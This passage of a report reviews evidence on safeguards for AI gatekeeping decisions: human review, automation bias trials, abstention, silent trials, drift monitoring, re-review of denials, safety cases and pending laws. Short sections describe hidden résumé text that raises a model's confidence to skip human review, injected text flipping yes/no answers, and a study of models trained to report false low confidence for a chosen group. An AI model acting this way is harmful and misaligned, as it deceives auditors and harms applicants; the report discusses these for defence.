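Another problem with the race test is that it compared "a Black man" with no description of race. A model might raise the priority for any description, because a caller who can describe a suspect may seem more credible or give police a better chance of finding him. Adding a version with "a white man" would separate the effect of race from the effect of having a description. The study also has no human dispatchers for comparison, and it tested general-purpose models with a short prompt rather than a product that a police department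 uses. It is best read as a warning about ambiguous calls, where a center would most want advice.

### Injuries and deaths

Nobody has publicly established that AI caused an injury or death in emergency dispatch. The closest case is that of Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old in Seattle who called 911 about knee pain in April 2022. A dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, and she waited more than ten hours for an ambulance despite calling back several times. She later died without receiving care, according to her estate's lawsuit, which the ambulance contractor settled in the summer of 2026.

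OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, links the software to a wrongful death lawsuit. But Hogan called about 20 months before the live prompts began, so they can't have caused her transfer. Her case shows how dangerous a mistaken transfer could be, and is a good reason to examine software that increases transfers.

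The lack of a confirmed death is only weak evidence of safety. A family that doesn't know software was involved has no reason to report its role, and Seattle doesn't track the waits that would reveal the worst delays. To find such cases, a center would have to record each prompt and the dispatcher's response, then link them to the ambulance's arrival time and the patient's hospital record. It would also need to include callers who never got an ambulance, because a search starting from ambulance records would miss them.

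## Experiments on human review of AI recommendations

Organizations mention human review more often than any other safeguard. Medicare, UnitedHealth and Seattle's fire department all mention it, and some laws require it. Records of real decisions seldom show how well reviewers catch errors, because nobody knows which recommendations were wrong. In an experiment, researchers can plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

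### What a reviewer needs

To catch a mistake, a reviewer needs both time to examine the case and information that did not come from the AI. Even a careful nurse can't notice a fact left out of the software's summary if she reads nothing else about the request. The reviewer also needs the authority to overrule the system without risking a penalty. *From model failure to system harm* (2026), an article on health care AI, cites a similar list: knowledge, mental space, authority and real opportunities to intervene.

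Reviewers often lack at least one of these. If the allegations against Cigna are true, its doctors spent about a second on each claim. naviHealth's case managers risked their jobs if they strayed too far from the algorithm's projections. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, has said that human overseers often have many cases to review "on a tight schedule", according to Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025).

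Participants in experiments don't risk their jobs by disagreeing with the software, and they usually get several minutes per case. If they miss errors under those conditions, an insurer's staff may well miss more. But participants also have less at stake than a doctor with a real patient, so they may check less carefully.

### Following a biased résumé screener

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people recruited online to choose candidates for 16 occupations. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control which group they favored and by how much.

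Participants who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to favor one group. For high-paid jobs, they favored the white candidates about 49% of the time when they saw no recommendations. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. Participants also followed a milder bias, modeled on tests of real language models, favoring white candidates 75% of the time when the AI did so about 74% of the time. Hiring experience made no clear difference, and the recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor.

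The experiment is good evidence that reviewers can pass on an AI's bias, but weaker evidence that they accept bad decisions, because none of the four qualified candidates was a wrong choice. Using the AI's advice to break a tie is reasonable in a single case, and each participant saw only three sets of recommendations, too few to notice a pattern. To find such a bias, an employer would have to compare outcomes across hundreds of applications, which someone reviewing one file at a time can't do.

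### Doctors given wrong advice

Experiments with doctors test more directly whether people catch AI errors, because a diagnosis can be plainly wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

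Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If that difference came entirely from the three cases with errors, physicians given the flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on those cases.

The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. A larger experiment, with 457 clinicians, also measured their accuracy without AI. Systematically biased AI cut it by 11.3 percentage points, from about 73% to 61.7%. Explaining the AI's predictions raised accuracy only to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. An editorial published with the study warned that time pressure would probably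 make such errors worse.

These trials included far more errors than a working system would normally produce, so their results show what happens when the advice is wrong but do not measure how often patients would be harmed.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built a language model into its electronic records. The model reads the clinician's entries and comments on the diagnosis and treatment, and the clinician can accept or ignore its advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 clinics from July to September 2024.

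*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* reports that an AI assistant's guidance to clinicians matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, and that risks in the clinicians' first notes disappeared completely in 118 cases. But the assistant gave actively harmful advice in 115 cases, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. The most common problem was unsuitable medication, followed by failure to mention a critical possible diagnosis. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

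Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 48 (42%) did not reach the final notes. Clinicians may not have recognized all 48 as harmful, since someone who ignores the assistant altogether also keeps out its bad advice. They left their notes unchanged in 62% of all cases, and if they had ignored harmful advice at that rate, about 71 of the 115 recommendations would have stayed out. Clinicians therefore seem to have been more willing to act on the harmful advice than on the rest, perhaps because it came up in cases where they were already unsure.

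The researchers then tested a newer version in a randomized trial, which Agweyu and colleagues reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). The trial covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care. Officers with the assistant wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The assistant cost about four cents per patient and reduced antibiotic spending by about 15 cents.

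Patients' health did not clearly improve. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the assistant and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the group with the assistant had about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers attributed no serious harm to the assistant, but the trial was much too small to detect rare harms. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits but usually measured short-term performance on a task instead of what happened to patients.

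In the trial, clinicians more often erred by rejecting good advice. An expert panel examined 1,000 outputs that came with a red alert, the assistant's warning that something in the notes looked wrong or harmful. The panel considered 918 of them safe and appropriate, and only 42 unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. It found 716 of the clinicians' decisions to follow or disregard the advice to be unjustified. At least 634 of those decisions must have involved advice that the panel thought was sound. Copenhagen's dispatchers also failed to act on some correct alerts, although most alerts there were false.

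Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda tried to have the assistant step in at key decisions without creating alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring warnings because there are too many. Telling reviewers to be more skeptical of AI could make this problem worse.

### How many errors review removes

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. Reviewers who catch 40% of the errors, close to the Kenyan figure, would correct 20 and leave 30, which looks like a substantial improvement.

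Reviewers also introduce errors. If they wrongly reverse 2% of the 950 correct recommendations, they add 19 errors. The organization has then paid for 1,000 reviews to reduce the total from 50 errors to 49.

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly reverse. Review reduces the number of errors only if

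*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

With *e* at 5% and *c* at 40%, *f* must stay below about 2.1%. This limit falls as the AI improves, so reviewers who slightly improve a weak system can make a stronger one worse. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the same reviewers correct eight and add about 20 new errors, raising the total from 20 to about 32.

### When people and AI do better together

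Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI on many kinds of task. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer to about the 70th percentile. But they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

The second figure is less certain because it rests on only 171 results, from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. AI agents also did almost all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, had found the same pattern in earlier experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Combining people and AI helped when people were better than the AI, and hurt when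 the AI was better. Face matching, which is used to check identity photographs, also fits the pattern. People with AI did not beat the AI alone in any of the earlier face-matching studies discussed in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*.

The meta-analyses don't measure whether human reviewers prevent the most dangerous refusals. A reviewer who does so may be worth having even if she slightly lowers overall accuracy. If the remaining errors differ in seriousness, an insurer whose model outperforms its nurses would be making a mistake by dropping human review because of these averages.

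Collaboration worked better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, as the recruiters and AI interviewers in the Philippines did. But the 2026 analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement, because those experiments also differed in other ways.

### Do oversight rules protect bad tools?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, people generally can't do the job the policies give them. Second, the policies therefore make faulty tools look safe enough to adopt, and let agencies and their suppliers blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. The policies can cause harm even if each reviewer catches a few errors, because without them an agency might never have bought the tool.

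Green wants to move the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The evidence on whether reviewers catch errors mostly supports Green's first point, with some exceptions. Green acknowledges one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's wrong risk scores. Since people can catch errors in some conditions, the failures of many reviewers may be due more to how organizations set up the job than to limits on human ability.

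Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, develop this into the best reply to Green. They point out that correcting errors is only one of many roles people can have in these systems. Others include explaining a decision to the patient and taking responsibility for it. A reviewer who misses most errors might still give a rejected applicant someone to reason with. Because each role needs different skills and working conditions, they argue that lawmakers should decide on the person's role and then regulate the person and the machine as one system.

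This reply refutes the claim that human review is useless, but it is consistent with much of Green's argument. Crootof and colleagues also criticize "carelessly placing a human in the loop," which is what a rule does if it requires a reviewer without specifying the reviewer's time, information or authority. The reply also does not rebut Green's demand for evidence, since an organization that relies on reviewers to catch errors should be able to say what share they catch.

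### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation can help protect their independence. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used this order at two clinics in Nigeria in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*. Health workers drafted a care plan, received feedback from a language model, and could then revise the plan. They changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, so committing to a plan first did not stop them from revising it. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot, and their accuracy rose.

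Neither study compared this order with showing the AI's answer first, so they don't establish that it reduces automation bias. The order does leave a record of the reviewer's independent judgment, which an auditor can compare with the final decision. But the reviewer has to work through the whole case, so an insurer that did this for every request would save little by using AI. It could do it for a random sample instead.

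### Warnings, training and planted errors

Another design warns reviewers when the AI's advice looks doubtful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again half the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw the chatbot's overall accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

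The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than natural ones, because the three rating models had no particular reason to share them. Language models share many of their natural mistakes, so a traffic light could show green for a wrong answer if the rating models made the same mistake.

In a stronger version, a second model identifies predictions that are likely to be wrong and withholds them, so that the person decides alone. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* that this can improve the joint performance of the person and the AI.

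The evidence that training helps is weaker. In the résumé experiment, participants who first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status made somewhat less stereotyped choices, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The physicians in Pakistan followed wrong advice despite 20 hours of training.

Feedback may matter more than a course. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten gave participants feedback on whether their answers were right. When people got both AI explanations and feedback, they tended to outperform the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.30 standard deviations, though the margin of error included zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse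 by 0.31. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so something else about those experiments might explain the difference.

Gatekeepers have trouble providing this feedback, since a reviewer who confirms a wrongful denial usually never hears about it. An organization can provide it by planting cases with known answers in the queue, including some with wrong AI recommendations, and telling reviewers afterward how they did. Airport security software does something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. The method also measures *c* and *f*, provided the planted cases include correct recommendations and reviewers can't tell them from real ones. The trials with physicians used planted errors only to measure performance, so their value for training insurance or hiring reviewers remains untested.

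### A second reader for denials only

A second reviewer could examine only the cases the first reviewer still intends to refuse. There seems to be no published trial of this design in any of the five settings, but the earlier arithmetic shows when it would make sense. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations are denials, 50 of them wrongful, and each reviewer reverses 40% of the wrongful denials and 2% of the correct ones they see. Suppose also that a wrongful denial is five times as bad as a wrongful approval.

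| | No review | One reader | Two readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 50 | 30 | 18 |
| Wrongful approvals | 0 | 19 | 38 |
| Total errors | 50 | 49 | 56 |
| Total harm, in wrongful approvals | 250 | 169 | 128 |

Adding the second reader increases the number of errors but cuts the harm by about a quarter. If the two kinds of error were equally bad, adding the second reader would increase the harm.

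The calculation assumes that the second reader catches wrongful denials at the same rate as the first, even among the 30 that the first reader missed. Those are probably the harder cases, and a second reader who sees the same AI summary and the first reader's verdict may repeat the mistake. The second reader should therefore start from the original records. An insurer could test whether a second reader helps by sending a random half of its denials to one, then asking independent doctors to judge a sample of the final decisions from each half.

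## Testing, monitoring and fallback measures

Human review catches some errors after a system has made a recommendation. Organizations can also test the system before using it, let it decide only some cases, and check its decisions afterward. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from hospitals, where researchers can often find out later what the right answer was.

### Validation on local data

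A model that works well in one place may fail in another because the people, forms or procedures differ. To validate it locally, an organization runs the model on its own recent cases with known outcomes, measures the errors and sets the decision threshold. For example, the alert threshold for the Epic sepsis score that suited one hospital would have missed many cases at another.

Most of the effort goes into finding enough of the rare cases. If a model catches 18 of 20 emergencies, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. If it catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 83% to 94%. But if only 1% of callers have an emergency, finding 100 emergencies requires reviewing about 10,000 calls.

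### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a tool processes new cases as they arrive, but the people making the decisions don't see its output. This can expose problems that tests on old records miss, without affecting anyone's treatment.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. It had scored an AUROC of 0.90 on images held back from the original data. When the researchers ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, the AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The model flagged all 523 kidneys as obstructed, although 387 were not.

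The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85, and a retrained model scored about 0.91 in a second silent trial.

Silent runs also test whether data links work, according to *DEPLOYR*, a paper on software for running models inside hospital record systems. Faulty links caused many of the early delays in Medicare's prior authorization pilot, so a silent run might have prevented some of those delays.

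Lenders could gain even more from a silent trial. While staff still decide applications, the lender can check whether borrowers the model would have refused go on to repay their loans. It can't check this once the model takes over, because those applicants no longer get loans.

A silent trial delays a tool's use by months and takes up staff time, and it can't show how people will respond to the tool's advice. Many trials also check too little. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 trials, and far more of them reported technical scores than checked the tool's output against what was clinically true. The review found no formal guidelines for silent trials, but an international project is now writing some, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

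### Abstention

A system that abstains decides only cases where its confidence reaches a set level and passes the rest to people. This reduces errors in unclear cases if the system is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. The share of cases it decides is called its coverage.

Suppose an insurer's model handles 1,000 requests, and people wrongly decide 12% of the requests passed to them:

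| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Model's errors | Model's error rate | People's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90 | 9.0% | 0 | 90 |
| 0.70 | 90% | 50 | 5.6% | 12 | 62 |
| 0.85 | 75% | 20 | 2.7% | 30 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 60 | 65 |

The model's error rate falls each time the minimum rises, but total errors are lowest at 0.85. Of the 250 requests between 0.85 and 0.95, the model gets 15 wrong, while people would get 30 wrong. Raising the minimum from 0.85 to 0.95 would therefore add 15 errors and give people 250 more requests to handle.

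*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves when raising the minimum confidence required for a decision makes a system more accurate. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.85 removes 150 requests with an error rate of 20% and leaves 750 with an error rate of 2.7%, so accuracy rises. Accuracy would have fallen if the removed requests had a lower error rate than the rest. An organization can check past cases to see whether a higher minimum improves accuracy before it relies on abstention.

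The largest live test was in breast cancer screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software labeled 57% of scans normal and about 1.5% highly suspicious, and gave no prediction for the rest. Radiologists still read every scan. With the software, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back a similar share of women for more tests.

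Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Some of the researchers also work for the company that makes the software. Among women screened with the software, radiologists found 20 cancers in scans it had labeled normal, or about one in every 7,700 such scans. Those women would have gone undiagnosed at that screening if the software had decided alone. The count excludes any cancers that the radiologists also missed.

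### Why confidence can mislead

A model's confidence reflects the cases it learned from, so it may be unreliable for unfamiliar ones. For example, a hiring model trained on one-column résumés might misread an applicant's two-column résumé as showing no work history. Applicants without work history were clear rejections in its training data, so the model could reject the applicant with high confidence.

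Doku found that confidence based on the amount of available data works fairly well when data are missing, as with a customer who has few records, but badly when behavior changes over time, because plentiful records can be out of date. In a test on film ratings from different periods, raising the minimum confidence required for a prediction reduced accuracy as often as abstaining at random did. Confidence measures based on how recent the data were, or on whether several models agreed, did better but did not solve the problem.

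Language models' stated confidence is a weak guide to when a system should abstain, and it was unreliable in the ChatGPT Health test. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites audits of models answering questions about brain scans. The models' average confidence in their wrong answers was between 0.82 and 0.97, so a system that abstained only when confidence was below 0.8 would let many of these errors through. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that giving medical models an explicit option to abstain helped, while using larger models or more elaborate prompts made little difference.

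Attackers can exploit systems that send only low-confidence cases to human reviewers. Hidden text that makes a weak résumé look like a strong match may also raise the model's confidence, so no person reviews the application. Separating applicants' text from the model's instructions is a more direct defense against hidden text. Attackers could also submit many confusing documents to overload the reviewers.

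An organization can also abuse abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that labels unwanted applicants "uncertain" and sends them through a burdensome review instead of refusing them. The researchers trained models to report low confidence for a chosen group while still predicting correctly, so an audit of accuracy alone would miss the abuse. An auditor can detect it by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy. If a model reports 60% confidence for a group but is right 95% of the time, someone may have lowered its confidence on purpose. This works only if the test cases include people from that group.

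### How people respond when the AI abstains

Calculations like the one above assume that people decide as well after the AI abstains as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure. These are the results for conditions on which the AI was wrong or abstained:

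| | No AI | AI's wrong predictions shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstention prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones than they did without AI. Each patient could have up to three conditions, and the AI might give predictions for two and abstain on the third. Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction to mean the patient didn't have the third condition, even though the researchers had told them not to.

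In an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, people saw either all of the AI's predictions or none, and abstention did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. Handing a whole case to a person may therefore be safer than handing over part of it, but the experiments' tasks differed too much to be sure. For gatekeepers, the risk is that a nurse treats "the model is unsure" as a reason to refuse.

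### Language models that follow written guidelines

Nurses who advise callers often use written guidelines, which list questions from the most urgent level of care to the least. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, built a triage system that makes a language model follow these guidelines instead of choosing the level of care itself. The model reads the notes from a call, selects one of 314 guidelines and answers its questions with yes or no. A fixed rule then returns the level of care attached to the first question answered yes, so an auditor can trace each recommendation to a single answer.

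The developers tested the system on 566 invented cases, using GPT-5.2 throughout:

| | Correct | Too urgent (over-triage) | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47% | 44% | 10% |
| Model given the text of the selected guideline | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| ALLMTS | 95% | 2% | 4% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the right guideline, and answering the questions one by one added a little more. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the model without the guidelines had to choose among 14 levels of care without being given the boundaries between them. With only five broad levels, it was right 67% of the time and chose too urgent a level 25% of the time.

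The guidelines' publisher also wrote the test cases, each to match a particular guideline question. On two sets of cases from other researchers, ALLMTS was right on only 41% of one set and 58% of the other. Clinical experts thought those cases contained too little detail, but real callers also leave out details. ALLMTS treats anything missing from the notes as a "no" answer, so a caller who forgets to mention chest pain gets the same result as one who has none. The developers are working on a version that can ask questions or pass the case to a nurse.

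Coverage criteria for medical treatments often have a similar form, so the design might suit prior authorization. An insurer would have to license or write the guidelines and keep them current. Limiting the model to yes-or-no answers also narrows what injected text can do, but the text could still change a no to a yes.

### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a change in the cases a system handles, or in how they turn out, that makes the system less accurate. A credit model trained during a boom may underestimate defaults in a recession. Organizations detect drift by comparing recent inputs, scores and errors with earlier ones.

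Monitoring requires good records. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, designed a standard record of each use of a medical AI system. It includes the model's version, its input and output, and, where possible, the patient's outcome. They tried it in four places, including an intensive care unit in Bern, where the records showed that 16.5% of a warning system's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already paying close attention. The hospital stopped sending doctors those alarms.

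The records also exposed a flaw that staff could not see. The system's risk estimate fell as time passed after a patient's last laboratory test, even for patients who got worse within the next eight hours. In New York, a model that predicted whether patients would keep their appointments became less accurate in severe weather.

Detailed records take up storage space and contain sensitive information, so the researchers suggest keeping full details for only some cases. Someone also has to analyze the records regularly. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes current checks as often manual and sporadic.

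Monitoring can reveal that an insurer's model has started denying more MRI requests, but not whether the extra denials are wrong.

### Random re-review of denials

Independent experts can measure wrongful denials by using the original records to decide a random sample of denied cases again, without seeing the software's recommendations. Mixing in some approved cases keeps the experts from assuming that every case was denied.

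The inspector general of the US health department used this method on 250 prior authorization denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. The 2022 report found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers have reversed a far higher share of appealed denials in recent years, roughly 80%. The inspector general did not test whether software caused the mistaken denials.

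The sample size determines how precise the result is. If a share *p* of the sampled denials is wrong and the sample contains *n* cases, then

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 100 cases, 3 with 400 and 1.5 with 1,600. If each case takes a doctor half an hour, 400 cases take 200 hours. A rise from 10% to 13% between two samples of 400 could still easily be due to chance.

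The method works best when written criteria determine the correct decision. Where they don't, a lender would need to make trial loans, and an employer could interview a random sample of the applicants its software rejected.

### Manual fallback for outages

A fallback plan specifies who takes over when the software stops, how they prioritize cases, and what happens to cases they can't reach in time. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) lists switching control between people and AI among the measures drawn from 60 studies.

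A backup plan that nobody has tested may fail. In October 1992, the London Ambulance Service introduced a computerized dispatch system that lost track of ambulances and sent some very late. Staff returned to paper when the system stopped working on November 4. The official inquiry found that the design included a backup server that nobody had tested.

Insurers can suspend their checks during an outage. After a cyberattack on UnitedHealth's Change Healthcare business in 2024, UnitedHealthcare temporarily stopped requiring prior authorization for most outpatient services in its Medicare Advantage plans. This spares patients a delay, but the insurer pays for some care it would have refused. An emergency call center must still answer and rank calls during an outage, so it has to keep enough trained staff to do this without the software, which reduces the savings from automation.

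### Incident and flaw reporting

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argue that companies need outsiders to find and report flaws in general-purpose AI. They propose a standard report form, disclosure programs that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared system for sending reports to every company affected. The shared system would be especially useful for gatekeeping, because many employers or insurers may depend on the same supplier's model.

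Medicine and aviation already have reporting systems, which work differently:

| | Who reports | What they report | Why they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Manufacturers and hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries, plus dangerous malfunctions in manufacturers' case | The law requires it |
| US aviation's confidential system | Pilots, controllers and other staff | Mistakes and near misses | They stay anonymous and can usually avoid penalties for unintentional violations |
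| Proposed AI flaw disclosure | Researchers and users | Flaws, whether or not they have hurt anyone | They get legal protection and sometimes a reward |

The reporting system for medical devices depends on someone noticing an injury and suspecting the device. This works better for a faulty pacemaker than for a wrongful refusal, which the applicant may never recognize as wrongful. The aviation system, which collects reports of near misses, is a better model for gatekeepers' own staff, such as a nurse who catches a bad recommendation. Outside researchers could run tests that staff lack the time or incentive for, but they would need access to the AI system.

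AI incident databases rely heavily on news reports. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *Move Fast and Mend Things* that the OECD's AI incident monitor lists more than 17,000 incidents and the AI Incident Database more than 1,600 reports. They also used software to search 5.7 million Reddit posts, and it flagged about 575,000 as describing harm from AI or serious worry about it. In a check of 100 posts, about 30% of the flagged ones did not fit that description. Such posts can still give early warning of a problem.

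Error-reporting systems can't measure how often errors happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported. Organizations also have to pay staff to sort the reports and fix the flaws they reveal.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An emergency call center might claim that software can safely answer its non-emergency line. It would then have to show that the software recognizes emergencies, that transfers to a person are fast, and that staff can take over in an outage. Writing the argument down can reveal gaps between these measures, such as what happens when the software recognizes a heart attack but the transfer fails.

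Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. England's National Health Service requires them for health software under the DCB0160 standard. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes X-ray software that first ran silently, and the results were used in its safety case.

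Critics say safety cases can become mere paperwork. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards. The people responsible had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence.

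An independent reviewer with the time and authority to look for counterevidence could reduce this problem, at extra cost. The safety case would also need updating whenever the model or its use changed, and it should cover manipulation as well as accidents. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. A safety case for a résumé screener would be incomplete if it did not address hidden text, which is a known vulnerability.

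### Which measures organizations have tested in use

Evidence from real use is limited even in medicine. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched for research on clinical AI after its development and included only 18 studies, few of which monitored a system in live use. The studies came mostly from high-income countries and leaned toward radiology.

Hospitals have tested local validation, silent trials and event records with real patients. Abstention, where the AI declines to decide a case, has been tested live on a large scale in breast screening, but radiologists there still read every scan. The inspector general has re-reviewed random samples of real insurance denials, though not to test AI. Manual fallbacks and safety cases are in use, but much of what we know about their weaknesses comes from accidents rather than controlled tests.

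The evidence for ALLMTS comes only from written cases, and the evidence for using confidence audits to catch abuse comes only from laboratory experiments. A shared system for reporting flaws to every organization that uses the same gatekeeping model is still a proposal.

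## Legal duties and the evidence on compliance

Organizations have adopted many of these safeguards by choice. Laws now require some of them, though several of the broadest laws have not yet taken effect. This was their status in early December 2026:

| Law | Status | Gatekeeping decisions it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses | Apply from December 2, 2027 | Hiring and firing, credit scoring, pricing of life and health insurance, emergency dispatch and triage |
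| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | In force since 2018 | Fully automated decisions with serious effects, in any sector |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Applies from January 1, 2027 | Hiring and lending, plus some decisions in health care, insurance and public services |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Apply from January 1, 2027 | Hiring, lending and health care, if software substantially replaces human judgment |
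| New York City's Local Law 144 | In effect since July 2023 | Hiring and promotion |
| California's physician-review law | In force since January 2025 | Coverage decisions by state-regulated health plans |
| Medicare Advantage coverage rules | In force since January 2024 | Coverage decisions by private Medicare plans |

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to delay them, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by member states, which had made compliance harder than expected. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment and credit assessment among the delayed uses. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical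 devices, start in 2028.

Colorado changed course more sharply. Its earlier AI law would have required organizations to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The Colorado General Assembly then replaced the law with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which mainly requires notices and gives people some rights after a refusal.

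### Telling people that software was used

Colorado will require notice before a tool materially influences a consequential decision, but a prominent public posting or link is enough. California's notice must explain more, including how the tool works and what happens to people who opt out, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice of AI use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The AI Act will require organizations to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

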